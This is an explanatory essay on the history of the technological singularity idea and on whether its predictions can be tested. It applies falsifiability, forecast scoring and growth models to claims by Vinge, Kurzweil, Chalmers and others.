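# Whether predictions of a technological singularity can be tested

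## The idea of a technological singularity and the words used for it

A technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms or ends human affairs as we know them. That intelligence might belong to computers, to people whose minds technology has enhanced, or to some mixture of the two. Writers have predicted such a turning point since the 1960s, and several have given dates. Critics answer that most of these predictions are too vague to disprove, and that they draw attention away from existing technologies and societies. Defenders regard the predictions as hypotheses with measurable parts. Judging between these views requires defining some terms, because people often use "singularity" to mean different events.

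### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article for a fellow mathematician and friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase may be Ulam's own, and the passage doesn't mention thinking machines or say when the singularity would happen. In the same article, Ulam noted that von Neumann had been wrong to think a new calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the Second World War, a prediction that could be checked because it had a time limit.

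*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published by the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965, describes a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and believed that human survival depended on building the first ultraintelligent machine early.

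Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the creation of superhuman intelligence. Contributors to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction have traced the term to his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. The version that spread was his talk *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. In it he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quoted Ulam's passage but thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without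 it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, then brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a claim that technologies improve exponentially. In the 2005 book he predicted human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in 2024. He describes the singularity as a period of very rapid change reached gradually, while Vinge described something closer to a sudden break.

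The word "singularity" had several meanings by the time David Chalmers (2010) wrote *The Singularity*. He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. In a third, very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Speed would go to infinity if computers doubled in speed for every two years of design work and the designers were themselves computers. The first doubling would take two years. The designers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed in four years. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop the process well short of infinity, and used the word only in the core sense.

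People disagree about where the metaphor came from. Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), traced it to black holes, whose boundary, the event horizon, hides whatever lies inside. This fits Vinge's 1983 comparison of the transition to the centre of a black hole, but is a weaker explanation for the 1958 use of the term. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a standard mathematical term for a point near which a function behaves wildly.

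### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Potts belonged to the Extropians, a circle of enthusiasts for overcoming human limits through technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the word in *The Singularitarian Principles* to mean "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute that year, wanted a name for a movement.

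Yudkowsky gave rough scores for activism, with 25% for helping when a chance turns up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. Other conditions served more to keep unsuitable people out. A singularitarian must see the singularity as a natural event that people bring about through technology, which excludes mystics. They must also want it for humanity at large, so a person who hopes to be the first mind copied into a computer and to leave everyone else behind would not qualify.

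The narrow definition of "singularitarian" did not last. In 2005, Kurzweil applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AI that is not confined to narrow tasks). A useful definition between these is someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about safely. A person can expect a singularity without being a singularitarian, for example if they think superhuman machines are probable but want governments to forbid them.

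### Three schools

Yudkowsky also drew the distinction most useful for testing predictions of a singularity. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, he divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart |
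| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make a future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could tell what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours can design minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, on average, until superintelligence arrives | Good, Yudkowsky |

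Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The horizon claim is the second school's claim that people before the singularity cannot foresee what follows it.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the horizon claim is right, the forecaster cannot justify predicting anything that late. If the explosion claim is right, the curve is wrong, because progress will speed up sharply once minds running at the speed of transistors do the inventing. The horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who says that machines will keep improving until they reach superintelligence is describing part of what lies past the horizon.

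None of the three claims depends on the others. Technology could improve faster and faster for a century with humans doing all the designing, which would be accelerating change without an intelligence explosion. Vinge read von Neumann's remark as describing this case. Progress could also be slow and uneven for decades until a laboratory built a machine that could improve itself, which would be an explosion without accelerating change before it. A superhuman machine that could not improve itself might still be impossible to predict, and then only the horizon claim would hold. Falling prices for computing power are therefore evidence for accelerating change but provide very little evidence about the other two claims. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three together into "Singularity paste", and anyone who does so can mistake support for one claim for support for all three.

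### Eden's definition

Eden, a computer scientist who ran a small think tank called the Sapience Project, came to nearly the opposite view. Eden's work on the subject began with a conference track in 2009 and produced a volume of essays and rebuttals in 2013. Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has the same three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history that people living before it cannot see past. Superintelligence is intelligence for which ordinary measures such as IQ tests are meaningless.

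The three-part definition excludes some accounts of the singularity. Ulam's passage doesn't mention superintelligence. Neither does the definition in an Extropian glossary that Max More (2001) compiled, which describes the singularity as a time when humanity's self-guided evolution "accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of what comes after. Eden also discussed the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson measures how much energy flows through galaxies, living things and aeroplanes relative to their mass, and finds that on a cosmic scale the next step need be no more important than earlier ones. Under the three-part definition, he can agree with most of the singularity literature and still deny that there will be a singularity. This is an advantage of the definition, because a claim with three parts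 is false if any one of them is false.

Two parts of Eden's definition are loose. Its examples of the accelerating quantity include intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output and Chaisson's energy flow, which need not rise together. The discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades, and a break that takes decades is hard to tell from a period of fast change. This difference now matters for judging claims that the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and added that it was all one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Altman describes acceleration without a sharp break, which fits Kurzweil's long period of rapid change much better than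 it fits Eden's definition.

### Machines, enlarged humans, and four verbs

Eden also concluded that even the careful accounts describe two very different events. In one, software becomes superintelligent, and in the other, people do by joining their biology to technology, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. Eden described the first scenario as often dystopian and the second as usually utopian, and blamed much of the confusion in the debate on newspapers that mix them up.

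One of Vinge's four routes, in which a computer network and its users become superhumanly intelligent together, involves both machine intelligence and amplified human intelligence. Vinge thought amplification might be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped it would be safer, but after looking over the proposals he was no longer sure. A reviewer had pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

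The verbs in this literature are ambiguous in the same way. Good's machine will *surpass* us, which compares abilities and doesn't imply anything about what happens to the people surpassed. Kurzweil writes that the singularity will let humans "transcend these limitations of our biological bodies and brains", and that afterwards there will be no distinction between human and machine. *Transcend* implies that humans reach a better condition, in this case by *merging* with machines, which is different from machines *replacing* them.

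Vinge moves through nearly all of these in one article. The abstract flatly predicts that "the human era will be ended", and a later passage includes physical extinction among the possibilities. In the part on amplification, Vinge proposes that every improvement in how people get and share information is in some sense already an increase over natural intelligence, and guesses that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. By the end, the best outcome to hope for is that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Vinge was openly exploring possibilities, but testing these statements would require quite different observations. The prediction had already come true when Vinge made it if a scientist at a workstation in 1993 counts as superhuman, but it has not come true yet if the human era has to end.

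### The dispute

This slippage in meaning is the critics' best evidence. A forecaster who has not settled whose intelligence will grow, by what measure, or over how many years can find a singularity in almost any future. Some people who take the idea seriously support this complaint. Eden admitted that his group's inquiry had reached no satisfying result by 2009 because it was unclear what the arguments under attack were. He also admitted that accounts disagreed on whether the singularity was an event or a period and whether there had been others before it. Critics also charge that talk of a singularity is a harmful distraction. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision, and that engineers and scientists ought to be working on problems such as poverty and climate change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it preposterous in 2017 and was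 more worried that people would give ordinary AI tools too much authority.

Defenders reply that critics are often arguing against the version of the idea shown in films. In the *Terminator* films a malevolent computer sends robots to hunt people down, and Eden found that nearly all the scientific and philosophical writers reject that story. They warn that a superintelligence might harm people out of indifference while pursuing some other goal, much as builders destroy an anthill when they put a road through it. Staff of the Singularity Institute likewise attributed the "robot rebellion" to science fiction and asked for rational analysis instead of storytelling.

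This complaint is fair when applied to press coverage, and the two articles that Eden singles out for attributing film plots to authors did appear in the press, in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica*. It does not apply to a critic like Chaisson, who answered the careful version of the idea. Critics are also not the only people responsible for mixing science with fiction. Vinge wrote novels, and his 1993 article cited a good deal of science fiction, including a story by Greg Bear to illustrate how fast the change might come.

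Chalmers has a better answer to the charge of vagueness. He writes the argument as numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. The premises have generous time limits. One says that human-level AI will exist "before long", which Chalmers defines as within centuries, so it could take centuries to see that premise fail. He also thought that even a small chance of an event this large would justify planning for it.

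## What makes a prediction testable

A prediction is testable if some possible observation, named in advance, would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) set a stricter standard, calling a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells a contrast he drew between Einstein and Freud. Einstein's theory of gravity implied a different shift in the apparent positions of stars seen near the sun than Newton's did, so Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Freud's theory could not be refuted in this way because it could explain opposite actions. A Freudian could attribute one man's attempt to drown a child to a repressed desire, and another man's attempt to save the child to the same desire redirected towards something better.

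### Why "some day" can't fail

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. By contrast, a claim that something exists can be proved but not refuted. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to find one can't refute the claim, because there could be one somewhere else.

"Machines will surpass us some day" has the same form as the unicorn claim, with time in place of space. It could be confirmed tomorrow, but no observation can contradict it, because however many years pass without the event, it could still happen later. If somebody instead predicts the event by the end of 2045, people can check on 1 January 2046. The date also has to be near enough for someone to do the checking, and Chalmers's "within centuries" is too distant.

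A claim without a date can still be testable if it belongs to a detailed theory. Chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties, and then they knew what to look for. Similarly, if a detailed theory described how machines will surpass us, people could test its early steps long before the last one.

### Blaming a side assumption

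Falsification is less conclusive in practice than in Popper's examples. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that nobody can test a single hypothesis by itself. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that this result showed only that at least one assumption in Newton's system was wrong. The error could be the idea of projectiles or some lesser assumption about how water acts on them. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body because he can't take the patient apart as a watchmaker would a watch.

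According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the Hungarian philosopher thought that scientists protect a "hard core" of central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it, and that they are often right to do so. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. Lakatos contrasted such cases with Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society. When it came in Russia, they explained this without predicting anything new that came true.

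A forecaster whose date for human-level AI has passed can likewise blame a lack of funding, a new law, or a misunderstanding about the word "human-level", and keep the central idea. This is not necessarily dishonest. Lakatos would ask whether the repaired theory leads to new predictions and whether some of them succeed. Moving the date by twenty years and changing nothing else does badly by this standard. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) summarised Popper's remedy as specifying beforehand the conditions under which one would give up one's position. Lakatos thought that a refuted theory can deserve to survive until a better one arrives. A missed date is therefore evidence against the theory behind it, but seldom enough on its own to reject it.

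### Scoring forecasts that give odds

Careful forecasters often give probabilities, which are harder to test. If someone gives a 70% chance that an event will happen by 2030, neither result contradicts the forecast. People can test such forecasts only by scoring many of them together.

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up this problem for the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they couldn't agree on a scale of goodness. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters give odds on the same four milestones:

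| Milestone | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0.00 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| D | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | | 0.21 |

The bold forecaster was almost exactly right three times out of four, but the confident mistake about milestone C drew a larger penalty than all the cautious forecaster's errors combined. Exaggerating also raises the penalty on average. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

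A singularity would happen at most once, so the squared error of a single forecast of it reveals little about the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance by 2045 will get a squared error of 0.16 if it happens by then and 0.36 if it doesn't, and luck could explain either result. People can also score the same forecaster's record on nearer milestones. That record is useful but indirect evidence, because someone who predicts telephones well might still predict superintelligence badly.

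### Four types of prediction

Most predictions about AI don't arrive in a form that anyone could score. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed methods for turning them into one. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional statements and claims that something is impossible, because anyone who believes such a statement should expect a different future from someone who doesn't. They sort predictions into four types:

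| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | An AI will pass the Turing test, by conversing in writing as a human would, by 2000 | The date passes and no AI has done it |
| Scenario | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow | Such an AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer | Somebody carries out the plan and it fails |
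| Metastatement (a claim about the field as a whole) | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new theory of knowledge | Somebody builds it without one |

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is a timeline, so it will be proved wrong if that year passes without one. Good's intelligence explosion is a scenario that starts only if someone builds a machine better than people at designing machines. If nobody ever does, his claim will remain untested. A plan is likewise untested until someone carries it out. Plans also face Duhem's problem, which is that a failed test may be the fault of a supporting assumption rather than the main claim. If an attempt to emulate a brain fails, for example, the planners can say that the scan wasn't detailed enough.

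In a 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the "most reasonable falsifiable version" of arguments that contain no clear prediction. For example, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand anything either, even if it behaved exactly like a human, so no behaviour could refute his claim. From the intuition behind it, Armstrong and colleagues extracted the prediction that a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind. They said it was too early to judge this prediction. Today's leading AI systems count in its favour if "brain-like" refers to design, since they are neural networks loosely modelled on brain cells, but against it if the word refers to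 hardware, since they run on ordinary digital chips.

Extraction usually makes a claim weaker. Bruce Edmonds, for example, used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That doesn't rule out superhuman machines, because a machine could still beat every human in every situation humans will ever meet. Extraction is also open to abuse, because a critic can extract a silly claim from an opponent's argument, and a defender can reduce a bold claim to a safe one. Even if everyone is fair, refuting the extracted claim doesn't refute the original. Searle could lose the bet about brain-like components and still hold that computers understand nothing.

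### Would the pattern survive a different past?

Some forecasts extend a historical pattern without explaining what causes it. In a 2012 blog post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, Armstrong proposed checking such patterns against alternative histories. The checker can change the past events used in the forecast without changing the outcome, or change the outcome without changing those events. If either is easy to do, the pattern probably isn't a law.

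Armstrong applied the check to the economist Robin Hanson, who treats the growth of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. From their timing, Hanson predicts another acceleration about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, when the economy would start to double every week or two. Armstrong replied that a different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years, which would change the forecast without making AI any easier or harder to build. Human brains might also have been much easier to scan and copy, in which case machine intelligence could have arrived long before Hanson's date. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns failed the check for similar reasons. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, passed because Armstrong couldn't think of a small change, such as Intel going bankrupt early, that would clearly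 have broken it.

The check has weaknesses. One commenter on the post imagined an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, which would shorten the gap between farming and industry from about 12,000 years to 10,000 but might move Hanson's forecast by only a decade, within its margin of error. Moore's law may also pass partly because nobody is sure what drives it, so nobody knows what to change. The check works better as a way of finding hidden assumptions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used it this way in *How We're Predicting AI* and concluded that Moore's law depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

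### Hard work and insight

The 2014 paper also distinguishes goals that people can reach by "grind", meaning enough work and money, from goals that need a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least when it isn't their own, and Moore's law is the steady result of many engineers' work. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting when an insight will come. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2014. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in November 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) confirmed the proof by computer.

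Many forecasts of AI assume that once computers reach a certain speed, programmers will manage the rest through steady work. Forecasters rarely argue for this assumption. If AI needs even one major insight, the predicted date needs a much wider margin of error. Most large projects need both steady work and insight, so the difference between them is one of degree.

Armstrong and his co-authors studied 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation, that such a date makes the forecaster's work look relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current career. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and non-experts chose similar dates.

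### Five questions

These difficulties lead to five questions that one can put to any prediction about a singularity:

1. What is the measure? A word like "brain-like" can refer to two different things, and the same evidence then supports the claim and counts against it.
2. What level counts? One AI researcher predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and readers had to work out for themselves what would qualify.
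3. By when? Without a date, the claim that something will happen can't fail.
4. Under what conditions? Forecasters who list their side assumptions beforehand have fewer excuses afterwards.
5. What result would count against the claim? This is Popper's demand, and a forecaster who can't answer it hasn't made a testable prediction.

The prediction "machines will transcend us" is too vague to test. "Transcend" might refer to intelligence, power or some kind of spiritual worth, and "us" might mean the average person or the best specialist. A testable version has to name a measure, such as the quality of paid work, and the level of human performance to compare against. One such version is that by 31 December 2035, a single AI system working alone will beat experienced professionals on at least 90% of test tasks in at least 40 of 50 listed occupations, according to judges who don't know whose work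 they are seeing. The prediction is void unless an independent panel has published the list and the tasks beforehand and runs the tests. It is also void if a war or law has stopped the training of large AI models. Otherwise, it fails if the system succeeds in 39 occupations or fewer.

This version leaves out any suggestion that humans will rise to a better condition or that history will change beyond recognition. Its thresholds are arbitrary, and 39 occupations would count as a failure even though it would be an extraordinary achievement. Machines could also pass the test in a world where people still make all the important decisions. Someone who meant a spiritual transformation would reasonably say that the test measures something else. The original sentence remains as untestable as before, and a success in 2035 would support only the part about ability at work.

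### Untestable, meaningless, false and unimportant

Popper offered falsifiability as a way to tell science from other kinds of thinking, not as a test of meaning. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, had held that a statement is meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it. Popper objected that this rule would make scientific laws meaningless. The rule itself can't be verified either. Armstrong and colleagues likewise concentrate on falsifiable claims as a choice of subject, without suggesting that other claims are meaningless. "A machine will some day be conscious" is easy to understand, even though there is no agreed test for it.

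An untestable claim may be true, and it may become testable later. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers lacked instruments precise enough to detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published.

A prediction's importance is separate from its testability. A forecast of next month's score on an AI benchmark can be testable and matter to almost nobody, while a vague warning about human extinction might deserve attention because so much is at stake. But people who give such a warning have to defend it by argument, and can't count successful forecasts about computer chips as a test of it.

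## Accelerating change and the curves drawn to show it

Accelerating change is the claim that technology improves at an ever faster rate. It is the easiest part of the singularity literature to test because it concerns things people already measure, such as the price of computing and economic growth. Forecasters usually present it as a steepening curve, but curves that look alike at the start can end very differently, and only one kind reaches a mathematical singularity.

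### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x be whatever is growing, for example computing power or the number of people. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x is growing, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly that rate depends on the current size of x.

If p = 1, the speed is proportional to x, and growth is exponential. The solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and t is the time since the start. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05 per year, x reaches about 2.7 after 20 years and doubles about every 14 years for as long as the equation holds. It becomes very large but is finite on every date.

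If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. For p = 2 the solution is x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t). With the same starting values, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero after 20 years, so x becomes infinite:

| Years | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

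The hyperbolic curve takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half. Chalmers describes computers that design faster computers. Their speed follows the same pattern, doubling infinitely many times in a finite period.

After five years the two columns differ by about 4%, which is smaller than the error in most historical data, so a forecaster can't tell from early figures which curve applies. The date of the infinity is also very sensitive to p. It comes after 1/((p − 1)·k·x₀^(p − 1)) years, so lowering p from 2 to 1.1 in this example delays the infinity from 20 years to 200.

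Double exponential growth falls between the two. Its growth rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but x stays finite on every date.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raised this as the first of two "mathematical quibbles", since many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth. His second was that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale matters little for computing power, which has a natural unit in calculations per second, but it matters a great deal for intelligence and "progress", which have no agreed unit.

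### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks technology speeds up because people use each generation of tools to build the next. In a 2009 interview archived by the Computer History Museum (2013), he compared this to biological evolution, which develops a capability and then uses it to develop the next stage sooner.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases its mathematical model on two assumptions. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = a·W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = b·V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = ab·W. This is the equation above with p = 1, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially.

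He then adds that total spending on computers, N, is also rising exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to the total amount of computing, so dW/dt = b·N·V = ab·N·W. Its relative growth rate, ab·N, itself rises exponentially, so knowledge grows double exponentially.

Neither version produces an infinity, but a small change in the first assumption would. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's derivation includes no measurement of knowledge that could settle which assumption is right, so it shows how acceleration could arise but not how fast it will be.

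In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" by comparison with a black hole, and he does not claim that anything will become infinite. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) treats his singularity as the point where the rate of progress shoots off towards infinity. His equations have no such point, but this mathematical objection does little damage to his argument, except when someone writes as though the curve itself determined a date.

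### Where 2045 comes from

Since the curve has no special date on it, Kurzweil had to choose one. He set the singularity at 2045 because the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
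2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computation. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's purchases will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶.

If a thousand dollars could buy the capacity of all human brains in the mid-2040s, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times that capacity.

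The predicted date depends on the threshold chosen. On these figures computing power per dollar rises a thousandfold every four or five years, so a threshold of a millionfold excess would give a date of about 2040, and a trillionfold excess would give about 2050. The threshold has changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while the publisher's description of his latest book gives a millionfold increase by the same year. Lowering the threshold by a factor of a thousand should have moved the date or required a slower curve.

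The calculation also equates calculations per second with intelligence. A commenter on the economist John Quiggin's blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years. He found that its speed had doubled about once a decade, because disks and memory limited the processors. Most of the gains came from better software.

### What $1,000 buys

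Computation per dollar is the part of the law with a clear unit, and its record is unusually long. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) plotted 49 well-known computing devices from the previous hundred years. He found that exponential growth began well before the integrated circuit and had continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He calls each technology a paradigm and counts Moore's law as the fifth. The economist William Nordhaus made his own estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) and found that the cost of a standard computation fell at an average rate of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012.

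Kurzweil's claim was stronger, because he thought the doubling time was shrinking. In Scientific American he wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing. He used this pattern to make forecasts with dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he expected that in 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. A list in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004) gives 2023 for the same step. A later list in the German trade paper Computerwoche gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

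All three dates have passed. The RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was on sale in 2019 at a list price of $999. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 1.3×10¹³ ordinary calculations per second. The forecast for 2019 was about 1,500 times higher. The RTX 5080, which had the same list price in 2025, performs about 5.6×10¹³, and the forecast for 2020 was still nearly 180 times higher. Kurzweil's $1,000 was in 1999 dollars, but correcting for inflation only about halves these ratios.

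A more generous count uses Nvidia's headline figure for the 2025 card, 1.8×10¹⁵ operations per second. This is within a factor of six of 10¹⁶, but the forecasts were still too high. The figure applies only to calculations that use four-bit numbers and skip many of the zeros. Much AI software runs well on such rough numbers, so Kurzweil could reasonably ask for this measure. But he didn't specify it beforehand, and his chart compares general-purpose machines going back to 1900.

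The doubling time has also lengthened instead of shortening. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil forecast another billionfold improvement within 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. That rate would have produced a gain of over a millionfold by 2026, compared with roughly a hundredfold at the measured rate. Getting from the 2025 card to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by 2045 would require a doubling every six months. At the measured rate, it would take until the 2120s.

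People who expected long exponential growth in computing were right, but the claim that the doubling time would keep getting shorter has failed since the early 2000s. Kurzweil's equations offer a partial reply, because they count spending as well as price. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, reported that the computing power available for AI had been doubling every three or four months. Most of that increase came from companies buying more chips, and companies can't multiply their budgets every year for decades, because spending on chips can't outgrow the economy for long.

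Critics have long argued that physics will stop the trend. In the comments under Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), one reader objected that anyone who accepts that computing has a limit is only guessing where it lies. Tyler Emerson, defending Kurzweil, replied with the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. The reader called this highly speculative but granted that it was a much better argument than pointing to a century of past growth. Lloyd's figure shows that physics permits much faster computers, but it doesn't show whether anyone will find an affordable way to build them.

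### Choosing the milestones

The law of accelerating returns is meant to cover far more than computers. Kurzweil (2001) expected the 21st century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure comes from assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at its final rate. The ten decades then bring 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years' worth, or 20,460 in all. Nobody has a way to count "years of progress", so no one could check the total in 2100.

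Kurzweil uses charts of milestones, from the origin of life through the first tools to the computer, as evidence of accelerating change. Each point shows how long ago an event happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, also collected lists of milestones. Everitt and colleagues report that in 2002 he found that a logistic curve fits the data better than an exponential one. A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting like an exponential and then levelling off. On Modis's curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990 and has grown more slowly since. In 2006 he criticised Kurzweil's case for a lack of scientific rigour. Part of the problem is that someone has to decide which events count as milestones and treat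 events as different as the first cells and the first computers as equally important.

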